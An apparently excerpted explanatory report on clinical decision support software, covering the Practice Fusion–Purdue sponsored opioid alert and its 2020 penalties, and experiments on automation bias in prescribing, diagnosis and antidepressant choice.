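Practice Fusion gave doctors its record software for free and made some of its money by creating alerts for drug companies. One of these alerts led to criminal charges. The main source is the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion formally accepted as true. The statement does not name the opioid maker that paid for the alert, but *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) identifies the company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

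Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which act for longer than immediate-release ones, are more dangerous, and earned the company more. When Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, they considered a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue it. By March 2015 Purdue was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion was offering an alert that could "influence provider behavior".

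Practice Fusion's sales staff calculated that Purdue would earn back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it paid. A revised estimate in April 2015 was for 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The employee who made the calculation told colleagues to leave it out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past data. The money came from Purdue's marketing department. The companies also agreed in the contract that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of a particular Purdue product.

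Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert, but Purdue's director of electronic marketing and a Practice Fusion sales director reviewed the drafts and proposed changes to make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016 the marketing director asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. The next draft listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

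The finished program had three parts:

1. The first alert encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the second alert suggested a detailed pain questionnaire.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, the third alert called for a treatment plan.

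The doctor could fill in the plan from an alphabetical menu of nine options. "Opioid Therapy" came sixth, with short-acting and extended-release drugs in brackets after it. The menu's bias came from the conditions its designers left out, not from any instruction to choose an opioid.

| Guidance | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| Start with immediate-release opioids (guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, CDC) | Offered both types together, even to patients who had never taken an opioid |
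| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain (CDC) | Listed opioids as one of nine equal options |
| Reserve the drug for severe, long-term pain that other treatments cannot control (label of Purdue's leading product) | Offered it from a score of 4, without checking severity or earlier treatment |
| Screen patients for substance use disorders (2016 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*) | Took its list of treatments from the article, added opioids and left out the screening |
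| Make a plan whenever an assessment finds pain (federal quality measure) | Asked for a plan only if the pain was chronic or the score was repeatedly 4 or more |

The CDC published its guideline on 15 March 2016, almost four months before the alert went live. Staff working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but did not use its recommendations.

The program ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and produced about 230 million alerts. In its first five months, alerts appeared during 21 million visits and reached 97,000 healthcare providers.

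In December 2016 Practice Fusion presented early results to Purdue. Only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had a lower pain score afterwards, the worst result of the five types of drug compared. Doctors may have given these drugs to the patients with the most stubborn pain, so the comparison was not a fair test, but it was still a reason to question an alert that promoted them. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program because it had not been through a proper legal review, but the program continued. The documents that Practice Fusion then supplied for the review did not explain the program's commercial purpose.

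### The 2020 penalties

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History* lists a criminal fine of $25.4 million, nearly $1 million in forfeited proceeds, and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. Prosecutors charged the company with taking kickbacks and with conspiracy, but agreed to defer prosecution on terms that required it to publish documents about the scheme and have an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

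Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme, whereas Janssen settled the Texas Risperdal lawsuit without admitting fault. Practice Fusion's civil settlements also covered unproven allegations about 13 other alerts sponsored by drug companies, and that the company had misrepresented its software to get it certified.

### What the alert did to prescribing

Practice Fusion admitted that healthcare providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That alone does not show that the alerts caused the higher rate, because doctors who treat more patients in pain would both see the alerts more often and prescribe more opioids.

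Li and Zhou made a better comparison. They used Medicare prescription records from 2013 to 2021 to compare 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other systems. They tested whether the gap between the two groups changed after the alert began.

Prescribing of long-acting opioids, which include Purdue's products, fell in both groups as regulators and public health agencies tried to curb opioid use. Among Practice Fusion's users, the average fell from 16.2 claims a year in 2013–15 to 13.7 in 2016–18 and 9.5 in 2019–21. In the comparison group it fell faster, from 17.5 to 13.9 and then 8.7. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert led to 5.9% more claims in 2016–18, or about 0.8 per doctor each year. They found no significant change in claims for short-acting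 opioids, which is consistent with an alert designed to promote long-acting ones.

The gap remained after Practice Fusion removed the alert. In 2019–21 its users made 11.6% more claims than expected, although the alert was still running for the first few months of that period. Li and Zhou argue that doctors had formed a habit. The effect was about as large among doctors who had moved or changed employers and so had new patients, which is evidence against another explanation, that addicted patients kept returning to the same doctor.

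However, the doctors chose their own software, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected how quickly they cut back on opioids. Their prescribing followed similar trends before the alert, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The records also list who had adopted the software, but not who saw the alert or how often. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain too, because at least half of the doctors' yearly records had no long-acting opioid claims, and percentage changes are hard to estimate from so many zeros. Li and Zhou also found an effect with other statistical methods.

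Nobody has established how many patients became addicted, overdosed or died because of the alert. Li and Zhou found that areas with more Practice Fusion users later had more Medicare patients who needed treatment for opioid abuse, but those areas could have differed in many other ways.

### Which checks would have exposed each fault

Anyone who read the lead rule would have seen that a two-year-old's smoking status did not belong in it. The amiodarone rule would have looked correct unless the reader checked the number 40 against the current drug list. A pain specialist with the CDC guideline could have found the conditions missing from the opioid alert, but could not have learned from its text why they were missing. A doctor approved that alert for Practice Fusion, so a review helps only if the reviewer knows the subject and is independent of the sale.

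Testing with any invented two-year-old who had not had a recent lead test would have caught the lead fault. Catching the amiodarone fault would have required a test patient who started the drug after its number changed in November 2009, because one created earlier would still have had the old number and triggered the reminder. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author retest existing rules after every rule change or major upgrade.

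The opioid alert would have passed any test of whether it did what its designers wanted, and its firing rate would have revealed no fault. To find the fault, a tester would have needed to compare the alert's recommendations with correct ones from a source outside the company. For example, the tester could have created a fictional patient with a pain score of 4 who had never taken an opioid, and checked whether the menu offered an extended-release opioid.

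In Boston, a complete record of who changed each rule would have been more useful than disclosure of funding, which would have made no difference there. Such a record would also have exposed the marketing director's request at Practice Fusion. Telling doctors that an opioid maker had paid for the alert would have given them a reason to distrust it, but not the details they needed to judge the menu. Li and Zhou found that the lasting effect on prescribing was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement got more public attention. Those states may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that some doctors changed their prescribing once they learned who had paid for the advice.

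## What prescribers do when an alert is wrong

Faults like those in Boston do the most damage when doctors follow a wrong alert or assume a drug is safe because no alert appeared. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds of error at Macquarie University in Sydney by having medical students prescribe with software that was sometimes deliberately set up to be wrong.

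### The Lyell experiment

The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of drugs to prescribe, much like the task of a junior doctor admitting someone to hospital. Only one drug on each list was dangerous for that patient, for example because of a harmful dose or an interaction with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

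Each student had three cases with each kind of decision support:

- **No support:** the software checked nothing, and the students knew this.
- **Correct support:** an alert appeared for the dangerous drug and for no other.
- **Incorrect support:** no alert appeared for the dangerous drug, and a false alert appeared for one of the safe drugs.

Each group contained one simple case (three drugs), one simple case interrupted by a dose calculation, and one complex case (eight drugs and a longer history). The researchers randomly assigned cases to conditions so that no condition always had the easy ones.

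Students could open a standard drug reference, the Australian Medicines Handbook, from the ordering screen or from the alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, so they should check the reference each time and believe it if it disagreed with the alert. In fact, the software was wrong in half of the cases where it was switched on.

| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
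|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug, all cases | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Simple cases | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple cases with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex cases | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Withheld a safe drug, all cases | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed 8% of errors when the alerts were correct, 49% when they had no software, and 78% when the software was wrong. The rise from 8% to 49% is the effect of losing correct alerts, and the further rise to 78% is the harm done by wrong software. Comparing only correct and incorrect support would have mixed the two effects.

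Complexity and interruptions did not measurably affect either kind of automation bias error. Lyell and colleagues suspect that their complex cases were not much harder than the simple ones, since students without decision support missed about half of the errors in both. The interruptions were also mild, because half-finished orders stayed on the screen and students could easily see where they had stopped. The result is therefore weak evidence that complexity and interruptions would make no difference on a busy ward.

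These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate such software must be to do more good than harm, assuming that the students' error rates stay the same however often the software is right. If only missed dangerous drugs count as errors, the software reduces errors when it is right in more than about 41% of cases. If withholding a safe drug counts as an equally bad error, it must be right in more than about 67%. Both percentages would be different for real patients, because every list in the experiment contained a dangerous drug. Most lists on a ward do not, so false alerts would matter more there.

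The study's design may have exaggerated the effect of the missing alert, because every case with incorrect support also had a false alert for another drug. Students who had worked out that each list contained one bad drug could have removed the one named in the alert and stopped looking.

### From students to practising doctors

Only 6% of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their own knowledge of drugs as fair. Someone who would miss half of the dangerous drugs unaided has little basis for contradicting an alert. A practising doctor knows the usual doses and risks of familiar drugs, and knows that a mistake can injure someone. But the students had no deadline, and they had a reliable reference one click away and an explicit instruction to use it. Lyell and colleagues do not claim that their percentages apply to hospitals.

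For a doctoral thesis at City University London, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) asked 26 general practitioners in the UK's National Health Service to prescribe for 20 written cases each. For each case, they chose a treatment, saw a recommendation from simulated software and could then change their choice. The recommendation was wrong in 30% of cases.

Overall, the advice raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. GPs corrected a wrong prescription in 68 of the 520 cases and changed a correct one to a wrong one in 27. Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one of these harmful changes.

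Goddard reports that GPs switched from a correct prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases, or 17% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Both figures understate the influence of the advice, because they include cases in which the GP's first prescription was already wrong. If the GPs were initially right in about half of the 156 cases, as they were overall, they gave up roughly a third of their correct prescriptions in those cases.

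The GPs also seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes that turned a wrong prescription into a right one or a right one into a wrong one, 28% were for the worse. Since 30% of the recommendations were wrong, this is about what one would expect if GPs were equally likely to follow good and bad advice.

GPs with fewer years of experience and GPs who trusted the simulator changed their prescriptions more often. Both groups also made more harmful changes, but there were only 27 of these, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.07 for each). GPs were more likely to change a prescription when they had been less confident in it. Four GPs said afterwards that the advice was unreliable, but each had changed two to four prescriptions after seeing it, and two of them had abandoned at least one correct prescription.

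The sample is a weakness. A mailing company emailed invitations to 3,005 GPs, of whom 119 opened the email and 23 visited the study's website. These volunteers may have been unusually interested in software. The GPs also could not reread a case after seeing the advice, as a doctor in a surgery could.

GPs followed wrong advice less often than the students did, but this does not show how much experience protects doctors, because the GPs had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the students saw the alert as they entered the order. The type of advice also differed.

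*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a radiology experiment that provides a better comparison of experience levels. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

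### Checking less, and checking without noticing

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) tested whether the software had replaced students' own checking. Their prescribing system logged which entries each student opened in the drug reference and for how long. They excluded the cases in which students were interrupted, because the interruption had come while they were reading the reference.

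Students opened at least one reference entry in 65% of the remaining cases, and 11 of the 120 never opened any. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug with incorrect support than with no support. When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it with no support, 27% with incorrect support and 18% with correct support. They may have spent more time reading with incorrect support than with correct support because some looked up the drug named in the false alert and found nothing wrong with it.

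Students who did not open the entry for the dangerous drug were more likely to prescribe it, though in simple cases without support the difference was not significant. Students who did not look up the drug in a false alert were more likely to withhold it. The researchers assigned the support at random, so the software caused the drop in checking. It is less certain that the reduced checking caused errors, because a student who knows little or takes little care may both check less and make more mistakes. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera still consider it very likely, and it is hard to see how a student could discover an unfamiliar danger without reading about it.

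Prescribers often made the wrong decision even after opening the relevant entry. With incorrect support, 46% missed the dangerous drug despite opening the entry that would have revealed the problem, as did 35% with no support. After a false alert, 46% of those who opened the relevant entry still withheld the safe drug, although the entry contradicted the alert. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". The team had checked that each entry was clear enough to identify the error, so spotting the conflict did not require pharmacology-trained reviewers.

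High mental load may be one cause of automation bias. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed earlier studies and linked the bias to mental load, particularly in diagnostic tasks where checking the automation is complicated. They suggested reducing the load. But when the team measured mental load in the prescribing experiment, the students who missed dangerous drugs had a lower load than those who caught them. For false alerts, there was no difference.

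These students seem to have put less effort into the task, rather than being overwhelmed by it. The finding does not fully rule out overload, because a student might start relying on the software when a case becomes difficult, which then makes the case feel easy. A single measure of load for the whole case cannot show whether the case felt easy before or after the student began relying on the software.

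Low effort also fits the explanation in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient safety magazine PSQH. It describes a general tendency to choose whatever takes the least thought and a belief that machines analyse information better than people do. That belief is often reasonable. In Lyell's experiment, students who followed correct alerts did far better than those who relied on their own knowledge. But they also needed a way to recognise incorrect alerts, and about half of those who looked in the right place did not find one.

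### Training, warnings and other remedies

Much of the research on reducing automation bias comes from flight simulators, and *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, summarises some of it. Making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Two-person crews were as prone to it as people working alone, which is discouraging for hospitals that rely on a second person to check an order. Participants who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not.

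Lyell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They list training about the bias, prompts to verify, and practice with failing automation among the measures that have had little success. Their own experiment gives some support for this view, since participants had very high error rates even though they were told to double-check. But every participant received that instruction, so it may have prevented some errors.

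*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of doctors who had much more preparation. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write requests to them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received them unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

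Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

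The scores average all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the flawed advice affected only the cases it appeared in, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so we don't know how much of the 14-point gap comes from physicians abandoning diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. Part of the gap may come from losing the good advice that the other group had, just as Lyell's students missed more errors when correct alerts were absent.

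In a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, Qazi and colleagues turned from training to warning cues. Such a cue should make doctors follow less of the flawed advice while they continue to follow the sound advice. A warning that made them doubt all advice equally would also lead them to reject sound advice. In Goddard's study, where sound advice was more common than flawed advice, that would have made prescribing worse.

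Explaining the advice may not fully protect prescribers when it is wrong, though GPs in Goddard's study mentioned a rationale more often than any other feature they wanted. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and explanations did not fully undo the harm. Trials that use only correct advice can make explanations look better than they are, because anything that persuades doctors to accept such advice will raise their accuracy. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors were most accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI and came with marks on the image.

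More accurate software makes fewer errors for doctors to miss. But Lyell and colleagues point to evidence that people check very reliable automation less, so they are more likely to miss the errors that remain. Patients could still be safer overall. If the software's error rate falls from one in ten cases to one in a hundred, doctors would have to miss ten times the share of errors to cancel out the improvement, which is impossible if they already miss most of them.

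Another approach is to have the doctor decide first, as MYCIN's successor, ONCOCIN, did. The review of sepsis software recommends an independent first assessment, as well as practice sessions with deliberately wrong advice. Deciding first is not enough by itself, because Goddard's GPs did so and still gave up some correct prescriptions.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

The diagnosis researchers Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also stop looking for the right one. If so, experiments that compare right with wrong computer advice measure how susceptible doctors are to wrong information, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for that.

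Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this directly, though in diagnosis rather than prescribing. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who read X-rays less often. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants saw them labelled as coming from an AI system and half as coming from an experienced radiologist.

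Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy in both groups of doctors, and labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI, but they relied on it just as much. Similarly, GPs called Goddard's simulator unreliable, but that opinion did not determine how they used it.

Doctors varied widely in how often wrong advice misled them. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Among the other physicians, 42% always did and 17% never did. None of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

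These results favour the objection, at least for advice that names a diagnosis, but they don't settle it. The study could have missed a modest difference between the labels. Every participant also received some advice, so the researchers could not measure how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with none.

The objection is also harder to apply to a missing alert. The software displays nothing false about the dangerous drug, so prescribers are misled only if they assume the software has checked the drug and found it safe. That assumption is close to what researchers originally meant by automation bias, although people may also make it about a human checker.

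To settle this, researchers could give prescribers the same drug lists and randomly vary the checker (software, a pharmacist, or nobody) and the message (a correct warning, a false warning about a safe drug, or no warning about a dangerous one). The software and the pharmacist would use identical wording, and, unlike in Lyell's experiment, false and missing warnings would occur in separate cases. If prescribers made more errors with the software than with the pharmacist, the excess would be automation bias in the strict sense. If they made equally many with both, but more than prescribers without a checker, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

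Whether doctors respond differently to wrong advice from AI than from a person matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the size of the danger. The wrong drug harms a patient just as much if a human adviser would have caused the same mistake. But if the source makes no difference, courses and labels that teach doctors to be wary of AI in particular address the wrong habit, and hospitals would do better to teach doctors how to check advice from anyone.

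### How one doctor can ignore alerts and trust the software too much

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts, which seems to conflict with experiments in which people trust software too much. *Deciding with the machine*, an article about nursing, treats both behaviors as parts of the same problem. It describes a nurse who dismisses another sepsis alert after weeks of false ones, and a novice who delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because "the system did not flag anything".

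Both habits make sense given how often the software is right. In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, a doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time. The software gave no alert for 8,965 orders, only ten of which were harmful, so a doctor who assumed that orders without alerts were safe would be right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who uses such software therefore learns both to dismiss its alerts and to rely on it when it gives none. In both cases, the doctor relies on a guess about the software instead of checking the patient's facts.

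This explains omission errors better than it explains why Lyell's students followed false alerts. The students saw at most one alert per case, half of the alerts they saw were right, and they had not been through weeks of false alarms. They also had not chosen the drugs themselves and could leave one out without consequence, whereas a doctor in a clinic who gives up a drug has to find another.

How confident prescribers are in a prescription probably matters too. The GPs in Goddard's study mostly changed prescriptions they were unsure of. Clinicians in the painkiller study also overrode few alerts about a type of drug that the patient had never taken. So a doctor may dismiss a correct alert about a drug they prescribe every day but follow a wrong one about an unfamiliar drug.

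Lyell's students made both mistakes within one session. They overrode correct alerts in 8% of the cases that had them, giving reasons such as "patient usual dose", which restated why the patient was taking the drug but didn't address the danger. When they overrode a false alert, many cited the reference, noting, for example, that it listed no such interaction. A written reason can therefore help a hospital tell whether an override came from checking or habit.

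A hospital that removes its least useful alerts should expect doctors to take the remaining ones more seriously, including those that are wrong. Doctors may also rely more on the absence of an alert, even though the hospital has switched off some of the checks. The Seville system partly addresses this problem by listing the rules that could not run. A doctor who sees that the software had no kidney test result has a specific reason to look for one.

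## Psychopharmacologists' rules shown to 220 clinicians

Prescribers who can see the reasons for a recommendation might be better at spotting a wrong one. Jacobs and colleagues tested this in August 2019 with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for fictional patients. In most cases the clinicians saw a computer recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. Some recommendations were explained with rules that experts had written.

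US law similarly exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the reasons for its advice.

### The rules applied to one patient

Two academic psychopharmacologists, with an average of 12 years in practice, wrote the rules, which linked symptoms and other illnesses to antidepressants that a doctor should favour or avoid, such as sedating drugs for a patient with insomnia. Jacobs, He and colleagues give two more examples, probably from the same set, in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*: favour mirtazapine for anxiety and bupropion for poor concentration.

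Doctors already prescribe partly by such rules. *Do Clinicians Follow Heuristics in Prescribing Antidepressants?* (2022) examined the records of 45,955 patients with depression. Several patient features, including being overweight or underweight and having sexual problems, changed a doctor's odds of prescribing a particular drug by 10% or more. These effects were modest, so other factors probably influenced the choice more.

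Suppose a patient has insomnia and hypertensive heart disease (heart damage from long-term high blood pressure), and sertraline, an SSRI, has not helped. The insomnia rule applies, as does the team's view that venlafaxine is less suitable for such a patient. *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression* (Perlis, 2023) describes two other common rules: avoid drugs that have already failed, and avoid side effects that could worsen another illness.

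To apply these rules, a rule-writer needs to know each drug's side effects. The University of Washington School of Nursing's *Side Effect Profiles of Antidepressants to Consider for Patients with Heart Failure* gives amitriptyline, a tricyclic, four plus signs for sedation and three for disturbing the heart's electrical conduction. Venlafaxine and paroxetine each get one plus sign for sedation. Boyce and Ma, writing for Australian prescribers, suggest mirtazapine for significant insomnia because it is sedating.

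| Drug | Insomnia | Heart disease | Failed SSRI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | For | No rule | No objection | Favoured |
| Amitriptyline | For | Against: affects conduction | No objection | Rules conflict |
| Venlafaxine | Little support | Against: can raise blood pressure | No objection | Disfavoured |
| Paroxetine | Little support | No rule | Against, if one failure counts against all SSRIs | Depends on how the rule defines failure |
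| Bupropion | No support | No rule | No objection | No guidance |

Mirtazapine is the easy choice, but it can cause weight gain. If the patient is also obese, a rule about weight would count against it.

The conflict over amitriptyline is harder to settle because "favour" and "avoid" carry no weights. If each rule counts as one point for or against, amitriptyline scores 0, the same as bupropion, to which none of these rules applies. But a doctor would see a large difference between a drug with a serious objection against it and one with none. HIVdb avoids this problem by giving each mutation its own penalty. Perlis, who also worked on the 2019 experiment, warns that choosing by rules becomes more arbitrary when rules conflict and need weights, or when many reasonable drugs remain.

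The paroxetine row depends on whether one failed SSRI is a reason to change class, as the Texas panel decided it was.

The evidence for the venlafaxine rule is also less clear than the rule suggests. *Adverse Cardiac Events in Older Patients Receiving Venlafaxine* (2021) compared 48,876 older patients who started venlafaxine with 41,238 who started sertraline. Adverse cardiac events occurred in 8.1% of the venlafaxine group and 9.0% of the sertraline group (hazard ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). The results were consistent in patients with and without existing cardiovascular disease.

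Doctors may have kept venlafaxine from the patients with the most severe heart disease, which would make the drug look safer than it is. The study also does not show that venlafaxine leaves blood pressure unchanged. Even so, the study is another reason not to code the rule as a ban.

### How five experts defined a correct choice

Five academic psychopharmacologists, with an average of 26 years in practice, scored 24 antidepressants for each fictional patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The most common of the five scores became the drug's official score, and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose. Because the experts scored drugs rather than clinicians' answers, they could not favour any group of clinicians. The MYCIN team had prevented such favouritism by blinding its raters.

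Using the experts' most common score hides disagreement. If three experts give a drug 1 and two give it 0, its final score is 1, although two of the five considered it the worst choice. A drug with three scores of 0.5 and two of 1 gets only 0.5, although its average (0.7) is higher than the first drug's (0.6). If two experts choose 1, two choose 0 and one chooses 0.5, there is no single most common score.

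All the experts involved in the study, including the rule-writers, came from the northeastern United States, so a clinician trained elsewhere could lose points for following a different but defensible school of practice.

The three-point scale may also combine very different mistakes. *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), an early report on the same 220 clinicians, describes a four-point scale of worst, poor, reasonable and best. The averages in the two papers are consistent only if the team later merged "worst" and "poor" into 0. If so, a slightly unsuitable drug scores the same as one the patient should never take.

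### Seventeen scenarios with simulated advice

The team recruited clinicians through social media, including an advertisement on a Facebook page for continuing medical education, and gave each a $20 gift card. Of the 220 clinicians, 195 worked in psychiatry and 18 in primary care. They typically had about ten years' experience prescribing antidepressants.

Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios in random order, choosing without advice in five and receiving a recommendation in the other 12. Eight of the recommendations were right, meaning the drug the experts had scored highest for that patient, and four were wrong, meaning the drug the experts had scored lowest.

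The researchers made up this advice and presented it as the output of a machine-learning model, with a predicted chance that the patient would stay on the drug and a predicted risk of dropping out. They attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians would not form a view of how reliable the advice was.

Recommendations came with one of four types of explanation:

- **None:** the recommendation alone.
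- **Placebo:** a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, which gave no real reason.
- **Feature-based:** four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- **Heuristic-based:** the psychopharmacologists' rules that were relevant to the patient.

The rules therefore explained the recommendations but did not produce them. When a recommendation was wrong, the rules on the screen could still be right and even contradict it. For example, a clinician might see venlafaxine recommended for a patient with hypertensive heart disease next to a rule against it. In rule-based software, a faulty rule would produce both the wrong recommendation and an explanation that supported it, so the clinician would see no such conflict. The rules could therefore help clinicians catch errors more easily in the experiment than in real rule-based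 software.

Two other features of the study probably made the effect of the advice look smaller. The screen listed five drugs, and in the wrong-advice condition the researchers changed only the top one, so clinicians could still pick a reasonable drug from the list. The 17 scenarios also used only five patient descriptions, with new names and ages each time, so a clinician who recognised a description may have repeated an earlier answer.

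### What the advice did to their choices

| Recommendation | Average score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 (0.333 to 0.381) |
| Right | 0.384 (0.365 to 0.403) |
| Wrong | 0.299 (0.275 to 0.322) |

Clinicians scored significantly lower with wrong recommendations than with no recommendation (p = 0.0018) or with correct ones (p < 0.0001). The small gain from correct recommendations was not significant (p = 0.366). Across all 12 scenarios with recommendations, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without them.

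A clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667. The clinicians scored much lower because they usually made their own choice. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to score lower, but they also tended to be more confident and to rate the advice as more useful. These links were weak and do not show that knowing about machine learning made anyone prescribe worse.

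Perlis later described the unaided result as an optimal choice in 36% of vignettes. An average score of 0.357 means this only if no clinician chose a drug worth 0.5. If the team did merge the two lowest grades, the averages and standard deviations in the two papers give a rough breakdown of the choices by grade.

| Experts' view of the chosen drug | No recommendation | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
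| Best | 20% | 22% | 13% |
| Reasonable | 32% | 33% | 34% |
| Poor or worst | 48% | 45% | 53% |

The estimates are approximate because the two analyses used slightly different numbers of answers. They suggest that wrong advice cut the share of best choices by about a third, and that nearly all of the unaided choices in the bottom row were "poor", with only about 2% "worst". If so, most of the low scores reflect doctors choosing a less suitable drug, and few reflect a dangerous choice.

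A wrong recommendation lowered clinicians' scores by 0.058 points on average, while a correct one raised them by 0.027. At those rates, advice would have to be right about 68% of the time to improve clinicians' scores. That threshold is very uncertain, because the true gain could be close to zero. Perfect advice would have raised the average score only to about 0.384, so in this setting a more accurate model would have helped little unless clinicians also became more willing to follow it.

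The clinicians rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5). Their confidence in their own choices was almost the same with wrong advice (3.62) as with no advice (3.67). A hospital that only asked doctors whether they felt confident using such a program would have missed the harm.

### Whether the explanations protected them

| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
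|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendations were correct, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When they were wrong, only the feature-based explanation led to a score significantly below the unaided score of 0.357 (p = 0.004).

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that clinicians used the feature-based explanations more because they contained less information and were easy to take in. A list of facts from the patient's record can make a recommendation look tailored to that patient without explaining why the drug suits them. If the screen listed the patient's heart disease as a factor, for example, the clinician would not know whether it counted for or against venlafaxine, which a rule would show.

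However, the results do not establish that the rules protected anyone. The heuristic score of 0.327 was not significantly below the unaided score, but it was also not significantly above the scores for the other explanations. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two sets of answers as independent, gives it an advantage of 0.065 over the feature-based explanation, with an interval from just below zero to about 0.13. Its advantage over no explanation was only about 0.03. A larger experiment would be needed to tell whether the rules helped.

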